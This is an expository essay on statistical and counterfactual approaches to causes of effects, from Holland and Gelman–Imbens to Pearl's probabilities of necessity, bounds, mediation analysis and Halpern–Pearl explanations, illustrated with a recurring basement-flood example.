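Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that statistics should begin with the effects of causes. He described a unit u, which might be a patient, a plot of land or a basement on one particular night, and two things that could happen to it, a treatment t and a control c. One outcome would follow the treatment and another would follow the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

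Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

If the basement would flood on Tuesday without power (1) and stay dry with it (0), the effect of Tuesday's power cut is 1. But nobody can see the same basement on the same night both with and without power, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. People get round it every day by assuming that things stay the same, as when someone flicks a switch on and off and concludes that it works the light. Statisticians get round it by averaging. If a coin flip determines which units receive the treatment, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average of the individual effects, although nobody has observed any individual effect. The electrician's 0.7 is an average of this kind.

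Holland thought that nobody could define the cause of an effect as exactly as the effect of a cause. Bacteria count as the cause of a disease, he wrote, until someone digs deeper and finds that the real cause is the toxins they produce, and then that it is certain chemical reactions, and so on without end. He objected similarly to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had proposed that a genuine cause is an earlier event that makes the effect more likely, provided that no still earlier event accounts for the connection. On that definition, Holland said, something counts as a cause only until a clever analyst finds an earlier event that accounts for the connection.

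A falling barometer stops counting as a cause of storms once someone measures the air pressure, but bacteria still count as a cause of disease after someone discovers toxins. The bacteriologist Robert Koch required that a pure culture of the organism produce the disease in a susceptible animal, and it still does so however much chemists learn about the toxins. Finding a further cause undermines the claim to have found the real cause, if that means the last one, but not the claim to have found a cause.

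Holland also limited what could be a cause. He compared three explanations of a student's good exam result: she is a woman, she studied, and her teacher coached her. Only the coaching is clearly something an experimenter could give to one student and withhold from another. He took the first explanation to mean only that women do better on average. He was unsure about the second, because making someone study, or preventing her, is not the same as her choosing to. But he described experiments in which researchers encourage some students to study and not others. If the encouragement affects the exam result only through studying, it comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, so Holland's limit on causes may be less strict than it looks.

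### Why-questions as a check on a model

Holland called the search for causes worthwhile but gave it no place in his theory. Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, find a place for it. Their example is a map that shows an unexpected number of cancers in one small area, which leads people to ask why. Something in the area may cause cancer, the people who live there may differ from people elsewhere, or the cluster may be due to chance, with nothing to explain. Suppose that a country has 1,000 districts of the same size, and an average of ten cases a year is expected in each. If chance alone decides where cases occur, a given district has a probability of only about 0.0035 of reaching 20. But on average three or four of the 1,000 districts will reach it, and people will notice those.

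If chance does not explain the cancer cluster, something is wrong with the researchers' model. Let Y be whether a person develops cancer, W the characteristics already known to matter, such as age, and Z where the person lives. Researchers who think that place is irrelevant expect Y to be independent of Z among people with the same W. The cluster is evidence against this, and Gelman and Imbens describe two ways to repair the model.

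One repair is to find a missing cause, X, such that what would happen to a person at a given level of X does not depend on where they live. Suppose a solvent raises the risk of cancer from 1% to 3%, and half the people in the district drink from wells contaminated with it while nobody elsewhere does. The district's rate is then 2% and everyone else's is 1%, but people with the same exposure run the same risk wherever they live. The other repair is to find a missing attribute, such as genetic background, that makes the association between place and cancer disappear once researchers adjust for it.

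On this account, someone who asks "why?" has noticed something that does not fit their model, which may be only an unstated expectation. Anyone who asks why members of Congress raise more money than their challengers is implicitly comparing them with a world in which all candidates raise the same amount. If a large gap remains after a researcher accounts for the candidates' quality, there is still something to explain. By contrast, the question of how much a $100 donation would change a challenger's share of the vote is clear, even if the answer is hard to estimate.

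Gelman and Imbens conclude that a question about the causes of an effect generally has no well-defined answer, even for someone with all possible data. For example, taller people earn more. One researcher may find that childhood nutrition affects both height and productivity, and another may find that health is the attribute missing from the model. Both could be right, and which answer is more useful depends on the context. Whether the pattern needs explaining depends on what the researcher expected, so data cannot settle that either. Gelman and Imbens still think such questions, which some researchers had dismissed as "cocktail party chatter", are valuable because they lead to better models and to questions about effects, which experiments and observational studies can answer.

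Defenders of this view are right that no statistical procedure takes in data and returns the answer to "why?". But that doesn't mean the question has no right answer. On Lewis's account, we should expect it to have several, since each gives part of the same causal history. In his earlier paper, Gelman thought it impossible to say whether the North Vietnamese won their war because of the Tet Offensive, American public opinion, the terrain or the skill of their general. He thought it difficult, but not impossible, to say why white pupils do better at school than black pupils. The question about pupils compares two groups, so a researcher can add causes until the gap between them disappears. The question about the war does not specify what to compare the victory with.

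Gelman and Imbens would count "did the power cut cause Tuesday's flood?" as a question about the effects of causes, because it is about the difference a named cause made. They have doubts about the open question, "what caused the flood?". One could at least try to answer the narrower question by calculating the probability of necessity, the chance that the flood would not have happened without the power cut.

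### Different effects with the same average

Even when researchers have identified a cause and measured its average effect, that average may not explain much. In *Causal quartets*, Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) draw eight graphs of a treatment whose average effect is 0.1 in every one. In the first, everybody gains exactly 0.1; in the second, the gains range from 0 to 0.2; in the third, some people gain a lot while others lose; and in the fourth, most people gain nothing and a few gain a great deal. In the other four, the effect depends on something measurable beforehand. A training programme might help only people who are already prepared for it, and a medicine might help neither the healthiest patients, who don't need it, nor the sickest, for whom it comes too late.

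A doctor planning a trial of a drug for high-risk coronavirus patients assumed that the drug would raise survival by 25 percentage points. Suppose that survival rises from 30% to 55%. Of 1,000 patients, 300 might live either way, 450 might die either way and the drug might save 250. Or the drug might save 350 and kill 100. The trial would give the same result in both cases, and in neither would any single patient gain 25 points. If a relative asks why one patient survived, the trial cannot show that the drug saved her, because she may be one of those who would have lived anyway.

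Researchers still have good reasons to report averages. A randomised experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect in its sample. To estimate how an effect differs between groups, researchers may need 16 times as many participants as they need for the effect itself. As a partial check on whether an effect is the same for everyone, Holland suggested dividing the population into groups and estimating the effect in each. If the estimates differ, the effect is not the same for everyone, but even if they agree, it could still vary within each group.

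### Knowing that it worked there

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, also point out that a trial's estimate is an average that applies only to its participants, who are often just the people who were easiest to recruit. Applying that average to other people, or to one particular participant, requires justification.

Suppose the owner's neighbours hear about the electrician's experiment. The house next door has a battery, so a power cut does no harm there. A house on the hill stands above the water table and has no pump. The figure of 0.7 is correct for the owner's house, but her neighbours cannot use it unless they know that it depends on groundwater and a pump that runs on mains electricity. Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to combine trials with theory and other evidence to discover "not 'what works', but 'why things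 work'". The need to know where a result applies is a better argument for looking for mechanisms than the claim that causes cannot explain without them.

Deaton and Cartwright also think people trust trials too much even as evidence about the trials' own participants. They write each person's outcome as the treatment's effect on that person plus the contributions of all the other causes. The difference between the two groups' averages is then the average effect among those treated, plus any difference between the groups in the other causes. Randomisation makes this second part zero on average over endless repetitions of the trial, but does not guarantee that it is zero in a single trial. If the electrician tosses coins for 20 nights and gets ten heads, the heads may by chance fall on the wetter nights, and a typical estimate will miss 0.7 by about 0.16. Over 2,000 nights the typical error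 falls to about 0.016.

The power still explains what happened in the owner's house during the experiment. The house flooded more often on heads than on tails mainly because the power was off. Deaton and Cartwright object to assuming that the same explanation, with an effect of the same size, will hold for the house next door.

### Known causes and unpredictable lives

We might expect researchers who understood the causes of an outcome to be able to predict it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this with a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from repeated surveys of the families of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families,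 they also gave the teams six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest.

The organisers scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

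Later research suggests that the six outcomes were not unusual. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes in the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

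Chance may make some outcomes impossible for any model to predict. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch competition to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model based on survey data identified 66% of those who did, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child had one. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76. A model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64. By simulating the chances of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, the researchers estimated that even an ideal model would score only between 0.86 and 0.94.

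Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, returned to the American families to find out where the errors came from. They divide the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here X is everything measured about a person and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. The second, learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true average for such people. If we know only that the power has failed, we should predict a 0.8 chance of a flood. Each basement will either flood or stay dry, so this prediction has an expected squared error of 0.16, and studying more power cuts won't reduce it.

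The researchers conducted 114 interviews in 40 families, deliberately including many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. Bella had a settled early childhood, but her father died unexpectedly after the last survey that the teams could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and, in the term for which the study recorded his grades, worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average was 1.75. His mother ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

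Nobody could have used these events to predict outcomes from data that stopped at age nine, but they seem to explain what happened well. The evidence for them comes from the families' memories, and nobody can observe how Bella would have done if her father had lived, so Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have been the causes. Still, people can explain an outcome afterwards even if they failed to predict it.

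A cause can also have a large effect when R² is low. If the electricity company improved the line so that the power failed on only one night in 100, predicting floods from power cuts alone would give an R² of only about 0.05, because nearly all the floods would happen on nights when the power was on. Yet a power cut would still raise the chance of a flood from 0.1 to 0.8.

When the Challenge's results came out, researchers had already published more than 750 articles using the same data. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile this work with the poor predictions. Researchers may understand children's lives less well than they thought. Prediction may be a poor test of understanding, which can also come from description or from measuring causal effects. Or what researchers know may be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives should be hard to predict. The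 second suggestion seems right about average effects, but it is less help to a parent who wants to know why their child is failing at school.

### Finding a root cause

Interviewers learned about the death of Bella's father by asking her family rather than by estimating the effects of 12,942 variables. The pseudonymous blogger tailcalled thinks this kind of search needs its own theory. In *[LDSL#0] Some epistemological conundrums* (2024), the first post of a series, tailcalled asks why people want "the" cause of something when statisticians recognise many causal effects, and why people want explanations of unusual cases rather than general findings. Over the series, tailcalled argues that root cause analysis is not a special case of estimating effects.

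One way to try to explain an outcome is to rank the variables that influence it by their effects. Someone who knows all of these variables, and the function that connects them to the outcome, can set each one to zero in turn and see how much the outcome changes. One objection is that the root cause may not be on the list, because it may be a combination of variables or something outside the system that changes several of them at once. Another is that the method needs a model of nearly everything that affects the outcome, which is usually impossible to build.

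A burst water main illustrates both objections. Suppose one bursts on one night in 10,000. A statistician who records 300 nights has about a 3% chance of recording a burst, so it will probably not appear in the data. But on the night it happens, anyone can find it by following the water back to the pipe. According to tailcalled, estimating effects across many cases favours common causes over important ones. The alternative is to trace backwards from the outcome, looking only at the parts of the system that matter for it, or to look for whatever was most extreme at the time.

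The data for root cause analysis resemble a set of accounts. If 50 litres of water seeped through the walls, five dripped from the washing machine and 3,000 came from the main, the main accounts for 98% of the total. On tailcalled's view, most causes are negligible beside a few very large ones, so people can reasonably look for "the" cause. However, tailcalled admits to having only some general methods and no complete theory of root cause analysis.

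The two objections show that ranking estimated effects is a poor way to look for a root cause. The first is close to Gelman and Imbens's view that answering "why?" may mean finding a variable that nobody had included. But tracing backwards still relies on knowledge of effects, since someone who follows the water to the main must already know that burst mains flood basements. It requires only a few such facts, while the ranking method requires all of them.

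The assumption that a few large causes dominate is also more plausible for floods than for school grades, where many small influences may add up. Where no cause dominates, a search for the root cause will produce a long list. According to tailcalled, a long list is evidence that someone framed the question badly, but it may equally be evidence that there is no root cause. Dividing the variance in an outcome among its causes is also difficult when the causes interact.

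The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Gelman and Imbens quote, describes how the two approaches differ in business. When a company's sales suddenly drop, its executives want to know why. An analyst can list possible causes, such as a disliked television advertisement or coupons that went out late, and narrow them to a few plausible ones. The company could instead vary its spending on each kind of marketing from region to region and measure the effect on sales. The experiment would be more rigorous, but it would measure how marketing affects sales from now on, not whether last month's coupons went out late.

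### What an average effect can explain

Measured effects can still explain a difference between groups. In the example of the contaminated wells, the solvent adds two percentage points to a person's risk of cancer and half of the district drinks it, so it adds one point to the district's rate, which is the whole gap between the district and everywhere else. Gelman describes much research on why-questions as a search for effects that add up in this way. This explanation does not show which of the district's cancers the solvent caused, but the question was why the district's rate is higher. Lundberg and colleagues likewise accept that researchers can estimate group averages well even when the people within each group vary a great deal.

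The contrast in the question also determines which average to use. *Causal Inference* lists several alternatives to the overall average, including the effect within a subgroup and the effect on those who received the treatment. These averages can differ greatly. If storms are so wet that the pump makes no difference, a power cut's average effect over all nights is 0.56, as before. But most power cuts happen during storms, so the average effect over the nights when the power fails is only 0.2. If an owner asks why her basement floods so often during power cuts, the answer is mostly the rain.

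No average effect settles why the basement flooded on Tuesday, because that question is about one night. Holland warned that if effects vary a great deal, the average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about, however carefully they estimate it. The average would apply to Tuesday if a power cut had the same effect every night. But in the original flood model, a power cut determines whether the basement floods on seven nights in ten and changes nothing on the other three.

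## The view that causal models can say why an outcome occurred

The owner knows that her basement flooded on Tuesday, which the average effect doesn't take into account. This rules out the two nights in ten that are too dry for a flood. On seven of the other eight, the basement floods only if the power is cut, so the chance that the power cut caused Tuesday's flood is 7/8, or 0.875. Gelman and Imbens doubt that the open question "what caused the flood?" has a well-defined answer. Judea Pearl is more confident about the narrower question of whether this power cut caused this flood, and he has a general method for answering it.

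### Working back to the night in question

The method has three steps, which Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls abduction, action and prediction. For the power cut they go as follows.

1. Use what happened to infer the noise terms. The basement flooded with the pump off, so U_Y was below 0.8, and it is equally likely to have been anywhere between 0 and 0.8.
2. Change the cause and nothing else. Replace the equation for P with P := 0, and keep the noise terms that Tuesday had.
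3. Recompute the outcome. The pump runs, so the basement floods only if U_Y was below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

With the power on, the basement would therefore have stayed dry with probability 0.875. The same steps work for the storm. The power failed on a stormy night, so U_P was below 0.5. Given that, the probability that U_P was also below 0.05 is 0.1, and in that case the power would have failed even without the storm and the basement would have flooded. If the power had stayed on, the basement would have flooded with probability 0.125. The probability of a flood without the storm is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2125, so the basement would have stayed dry with probability 0.7875.

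An experiment skips the first step, which is to infer the background conditions from what happened. If the electrician keeps the power on for a night picked at random, the chance of a flood is 0.1. For Tuesday it is 0.125, because Tuesday's flood is evidence that the ground was fairly wet. The gap is larger in a case Pearl describes. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a room contains both oxygen and a burning match, or neither. An experimenter who strikes matches in many such rooms starts a fire half the time. But a room without a fire must have no oxygen, so striking a match there would have done nothing.

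Pearl also uses the method to argue against the rule, defended by Holland, that a cause must be something an experimenter could change. Nobody could practically remove the oxygen from a house, but oxygen and matches have the same role in the equation for the fire. In Pearl's view, a rule under which questions about oxygen are ill-defined would prevent people from asking what caused the fire.

To say why an outcome occurred, the modeller needs an equation for each variable and the probabilities of the noise terms. The causal graph and the results of every possible experiment are not enough, and much of the dispute about single cases concerns where this extra information comes from.

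### Necessity and sufficiency

Lawyers and epidemiologists often ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular cause. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define two quantities that separate this question from a related one:

- The probability of necessity is the probability that Y would not have occurred without X, given that both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that Y would have occurred with X, given that neither occurred.

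The 0.875 is the power cut's probability of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that a power cut would have flooded the basement on a night when the power stayed on and the basement stayed dry.

Without a full set of equations, data still limit what these probabilities can be. Let p1 be the chance of a flood when the cause is present and p0 the chance when it is absent, and suppose that nothing confounds the two. Some share of nights, q, would flood either way. Since these nights are among those that flood without the cause, q is at most p0. It is also at least p1 + p0 − 1, because two groups of nights that add up to more than all the nights must overlap. The nights that flood only with the cause make up p1 − q, so the probability of necessity is (p1 − q) / p1. Putting in the largest and smallest values of q shows that it lies between

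max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) and min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without a further assumption. Similar reasoning shows that the probability of sufficiency is at least (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), or 0 if that is negative, and at most p1 / (1 − p0), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

| Cause | p1 | p0 | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
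| Power cut | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Storm | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.52 |

In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the harm would more probably than not have been avoided but for the defendant's act. The power cut and the storm both pass this test easily, and they should, since the flood probably would not have happened without both. Necessity therefore does not distinguish a cause from the cause of that cause.

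Pearl uses the probability of sufficiency to explain why people blame a match for a fire rather than the oxygen in the room. The fire needed both, so each has a probability of necessity of 1. But rooms nearly always contain oxygen, and people seldom strike matches in them, so in a room without a fire, striking a match would almost always be enough to start one, while adding oxygen almost never would.

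In the flood model, the power cut ranks above the storm on sufficiency, but water coming over the rim of the pump's pit ranks above both, as it does on Brandon's test. Researchers have built other measures for choosing between a cause and its own cause, such as the probability that a variable is the root cause and the variable's intrinsic contribution to the outcome.

### Why experiments leave a range

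The flood model gives exactly 0.875 for the power cut, the bottom of the range, because it satisfies monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome. In the model, every night that would flood with the pump running would also flood with it stopped. Tian and Pearl showed that the lower bound is the exact answer whenever monotonicity holds and nothing confounds cause and outcome.

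Another house could give the same experimental results but break the assumption. Suppose its pump can handle any amount of groundwater, but on the driest tenth of nights it runs dry, overheats and sets off a sprinkler in the basement. With the power off, this basement floods when U_Y is below 0.8, as before. With the power on, it floods only when the sprinkler goes off. The electrician's coin-toss experiment again gives flood rates of 0.8 with the power off and 0.1 with it on. But there is no night on which the basement would flood both with and without power, so each flood during a power cut would have been avoided with the power on, and the probability of necessity is 1.

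A third possibility is that U_Y stands for pure chance, and its value would have been drawn again if the power had stayed on. Tuesday's flood is then no evidence about what would have happened with the pump running, so the answer is 0.9. We could not tell these three houses apart by experimenting with power cuts, because each night happens only once.

When the average effect is zero, the data may give no information about whether a cause made the difference in a particular case. In another of Pearl's examples, a player guesses how a fair coin will land and wins or loses a dollar. Guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so the bounds on the probability that a winning guess made the difference run from 0 to 1. Yet a player who has just won can be sure that the other guess would have lost. If the casino ignored the guess and paid out at random, the experimental results would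 be the same, but the guess would have made no difference.

Philip Dawid has long warned about the gap between what a cause can do and what it did in a particular case. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate it with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court distinguished between whether Lipitor can cause diabetes and whether it caused a particular woman's diabetes. It thought the first claim arguable only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and found the second unproven in the two test cases. Dawid and Musio point out that the second question is odd for a statistician because there is no unknown event to estimate. Everyone agrees that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, and only the relation between the two events is in doubt.

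If a drug more than doubles the risk of a disease, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is above 0.5, and a court might conclude that the drug probably caused the disease in a similar patient. A smaller increase in risk does not show that the drug probably didn't cause it. If a drug raises the risk from 2% to 3%, the probability of necessity is between 0.33 and 1, so the evidence leaves open whether the drug probably caused a claimant's disease.

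The question may also be vague. If we ask whether a woman developed diabetes because she took 80 milligrams, we could mean rather than 40 or rather than nothing. Dawid and Musio think that even a precise question leaves a choice about what to hold fixed. American states sued tobacco companies for the extra cost of treating smokers, saying that the companies had hidden what they knew. If the companies had spoken up, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. The lawsuits seem to require a comparison with a world in which people lived just as long but in better health. Dawid and Musio write that choosing that world is "a matter of imagination rather than science".

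That goes too far as a general claim about single cases. In the flood example, the groundwater really is the same whether or not a tree falls on a power line, so we don't have to imagine it staying fixed. The tobacco case is harder because what the companies did affected lifespan, but the argument in the lawsuits requires holding lifespan fixed.

### Evidence that narrows the range

Measuring more about each case can narrow the bounds on the probability of necessity without assuming monotonicity. Suppose the electrician also recorded whether each night was in the wetter or the drier half. On wetter nights, the basement always floods when the power is out and floods with probability 0.2 when it is on, so the two bounds meet at 0.8. On drier nights, the corresponding probabilities are 0.6 and 0, and the bounds meet at 1. Five-eighths of the floods during power cuts happen on wetter nights.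 The probability of necessity is therefore 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.875, even if the owner has no record of how wet Tuesday was. The house with the sprinkler would have produced different records, with no floods on wet nights when the power was on. Dawid and Musio give the general formulas for this refinement. The calculation assumes that the nights in the data resemble Tuesday.

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Causes of Effects by Posterior Effects of Causes*, extended the approach to several causes that may affect one another. They define a cause's posterior effect as its average effect among cases that match everything observed about the case in question, including what happened after the cause. According to Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework*, this one measure covers both kinds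 of causal question. If we know only a patient's age, the posterior effect of smoking is the ordinary average effect for people of that age. If we know instead that she smoked and has lung cancer, it is the probability of necessity.

If the owner knows only that there was a storm and a flood, the storm's posterior effect is 0.7. Once she learns that the power failed, it rises to 0.7875, because she can rule out the possibility that the power stayed on and the ground alone flooded the basement. These exact figures require that every cause is monotonic, meaning that it never prevents a later event in the chain, and that there are no unmeasured common causes.

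Geng and colleagues compare this with ordinary diagnosis. In their invented example, a patient has a symptom that one disease can cause and a second disease cannot. Given the symptom, the patient has the first disease with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.58. A doctor who diagnoses the second disease will be wrong less often, in 42% of cases rather than 55%, but treating that disease can never remove the symptom. Which method is better depends on whether the doctor wants to know what the patient has or why the patient has the symptom.

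Other researchers have studied outcomes that aren't simply yes or no. *Assessing the Causes of Continuous Effects by Posterior Effects of Causes* (2024) treats continuous outcomes, because dividing a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" and "normal" loses information. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) treats outcomes with several ordered levels, and shows that an effect can change sign once the observed outcome is taken into account. In one application, job training raised incomes on average, but it was mostly not the reason people had high incomes after training, because they would probably have earned as much without it.

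Two causes can also produce an outcome together that neither would have produced alone. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, using data on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer among men in Telemark, Norway, in the early 1980s.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

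A smoker who worked with asbestos develops lung cancer. If neither exposure ever prevents the disease, and nothing confounds the comparison, the probability that he would have escaped it without smoking is 1 − 0.67 / 4.51, or 85%. The probability that he would have escaped it without the asbestos is 79%. These add up to more than 100% because, under the same assumptions, between 67% and 79% of lung cancers in people with both exposures required both.

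To get a single figure, Luo and colleagues bring in a second outcome, such as body weight, and assume that it follows a normal distribution whose mean or spread differs between the types of patient. Someone who would get cancer only from the combination would then tend to have a different weight from someone who would get it from smoking alone. This gives 71%. But the survey included no weights, so they generated them by computer, and the 71% only illustrates the method. The range of 67% to 79% is better evidence about the Norwegian patients, since it rests on their actual rates and needs no assumption about weight.

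Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, ask what can be inferred without monotonicity when every variable in the model was recorded for the case in question. They assume that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. In their simplest example, X leads to M and M leads to Y. M occurs with probability 0.6 if X does and 0.3 if not, and Y occurs with probability 0.8 if M does and 0.2 if not. In the recorded case, all three occurred.

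Without X, M would still have occurred with a probability of at most 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If M had not occurred, Y would still have occurred with a probability of at most 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The probability that Y would have occurred without X is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the probability of necessity is between 0.375 and 1. Someone who had data only on X and Y, and did not know that M occurred, could conclude only that it was above 0.32. Zhou and Sun prove that one model can reach both maximums at once, so tighter bounds require further assumptions.

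Their method also applies to the storm. Dawid and Musio describe an intermediate situation, in which past data include the mediator but nobody recorded it in the case at hand. Such data lower the upper bound and leave the lower bound unchanged.

| What the owner knows about Tuesday and other nights | Probability that the flood needed the storm |
|---|---|
| There was a storm and a flood, and how often floods follow storms | 0.7 to 1 |
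| Also how often storms cut the power and power cuts lead to floods | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Also that the power failed on Tuesday | 0.7875 to 1 |
| Also that monotonicity holds at each link | 0.7875 |

Zhou and Sun's larger example is a simulated chemical reactor that shut down after a cooling valve failed while the feed's composition was far from normal. The probability that repairing the valve would have prevented the severe shutdown is between 0.67 and 0.97, compared with between 0.12 and 0.22 for correcting the feed. Because these ranges do not overlap, an engineer can tell that repairing the valve would have been more likely to help without knowing either probability exactly.

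Zhou and Sun's results on real data were less informative. They used a national health survey of 5,530 American adults to study people who were inactive, ate poorly, had a history of heart disease and had the most serious category of high blood pressure. Only 42 people met all four conditions. The probability that exercise would have prevented such a person's high blood pressure was between 0.013 and 1, which is almost no information. The probability that not having heart disease would have prevented it was between 0.51 and 0.97, but allowing for the small sample widened this to between 0.17 and 1. The analysis also places heart disease before high blood pressure in the causal order, although high blood pressure is a well-established cause of heart disease. If that order is wrong for many of these people, their high blood pressure did not arise through the causal chain that the bounds assume.

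### Dividing an effect among its routes

Knowing that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause does not explain how the cause produced it. Gonçalves (2025), in *Probabilities of causation and post-infection outcomes*, connects these two questions using the example of unvaccinated people hospitalized by an infection. Vaccination might have kept one of them out of hospital by preventing the infection or by making it milder. In one hypothetical scenario, the probability that vaccination would have kept such a person out of hospital is 0.56, of which 0.22 comes from preventing the infection and 0.33 from making it milder. Gonçalves adds that no trial could reveal this split without strong assumptions.

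Mediation analysis splits average effects in this way, and the simplest case is linear. Suppose each hour of rain raises the groundwater by 2 centimetres, each centimetre puts 3 litres of water on the basement floor, and each hour of rain also brings in 1 litre through a window. An hour of rain then adds 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 litres, 6 through the groundwater and 1 directly, so shutting the window would keep out one seventh of the water.

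When effects vary with circumstances, multiplying along the arrows no longer works, so researchers define effects by comparing imagined situations. The natural direct effect of a storm on a flood is the difference the storm would make if the power supply stayed as it would have been without the storm. The natural indirect effect is the difference made by letting the power supply change as the storm would change it, with the storm still present. The two always add up to the total effect. In the original flood model, the storm acts only through the power supply, so its natural indirect effect is the whole effect, 0.315.

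The direct and indirect effects can add up to the total effect in more than one way. A very wet storm, for example, floods the basement nine times in ten whether or not the pump runs. It raises the chance of a flood from 0.135 to 0.9, a total effect of 0.765. During such a storm the state of the power supply makes no difference, so the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 0.765. The analyst could instead measure the indirect effect in calm weather, by giving a calm night the power supply of a stormy one. The indirect effect is then 0.315 and the direct effect is 0.45. Both splits are correct. They differ because the storm and the power cut interact, since a power cut raises the chance of a flood in calm weather but not during a very wet storm.

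The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who wrote a standard book on these methods in 2015, treats mediation and interaction as the two main ways of explaining an effect. Mediation analysis shows how a cause works, and interaction analysis shows for whom or under what conditions it works. These are real explanations, and they cover much of what mechanists ask for. But they describe averages, so they do not settle why a particular basement flooded on a particular day. They also explain how a cause works only in terms of the mediators that researchers have measured.

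Estimating natural effects requires an assumption that no experiment can check. The natural direct effect involves a night with a storm but with the power supply as it would have been without one. To observe this, an experimenter would have to record the state of the power on a calm night, then rerun the same night with a storm and the power set to that state. Analysts therefore assume that, after adjusting for measured factors, the state the power supply would have been in without a storm is independent of how the basement would respond in one. This is called the "cross-world" assumption because it links what would happen in two worlds that cannot both occur. Randomising storms and power cuts would show how the power supply responds to storms and how the basement responds to both, but not whether these responses are independent. The flood model satisfies the assumption only because its noise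 terms are independent by construction.

The ordinary direct effect, with the power kept on for everyone, avoids the problem because an experimenter could in principle measure it. But it has no matching indirect effect to make up the rest of the total effect, so researchers cannot use it to calculate how much of the storm's effect goes through the power supply.

Zhou and Sun apply the natural effects to their single reactor incident. They assume that the noise terms are independent, but make no assumption about how each part of the reactor would have responded to other conditions. The valve's direct effect, apart from any change in pressure, was between 0.54 and 0.83. Its effect through pressure was between 0.07 and 0.24 under one way of splitting the total effect, and between 0.24 and 0.46 under the other. At least under the first split, most of the valve's effect did not go through pressure.

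### What the asker already knows

Each of these methods assumes that someone has already asked about a particular cause. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Pearl tried to say when a fact counts as an explanation for the person who asks. Their definition, in *Causes and Explanations*, is relative to what that person knows, which they represent by the set of situations the person considers possible. Each situation fixes all the noise terms. Leaving out technicalities, "the power failed" explains the flood to someone if it meets four conditions:

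- The asker already accepts that the basement flooded.
- In the situations that she considers possible, a power cut would be enough to flood the basement, and where one happened it helped to cause the flood.
- No part of the proposed explanation is superfluous.
- She does not already know that the power failed. It failed in some of the situations she considers possible and not in others.

Under the last condition, whether a cause with its own cause explains an outcome depends on what the person already knows, which is an unusual answer. Two people can need different explanations even when the causes and the equations are the same. Suppose the owner is away on Tuesday. She has seen the storm on the news, and when a neighbour tells her about the flood, she thinks that either the power failed or the ground was too wet for the pump. "The power failed" is an explanation for her, and "there was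 a storm" is not, because she already knew that. Her son is at home in the dark. He knows that the power failed and that the pump stopped, but he does not know whether a storm or a lorry brought down the line. "There was a storm" is an explanation for him, and "the power failed" is not, because he already knows it.

The second condition makes the definition demanding. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a forest fire for which lightning and a dropped match are both possible causes. If the asker knows that either would be enough to start a fire, each is an explanation. If she cannot rule out that the fire needed both, only the two together are an explanation, because lightning alone might not have been enough. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the explanation of why it broke is likewise one throw or both,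 depending on what the asker considers possible.

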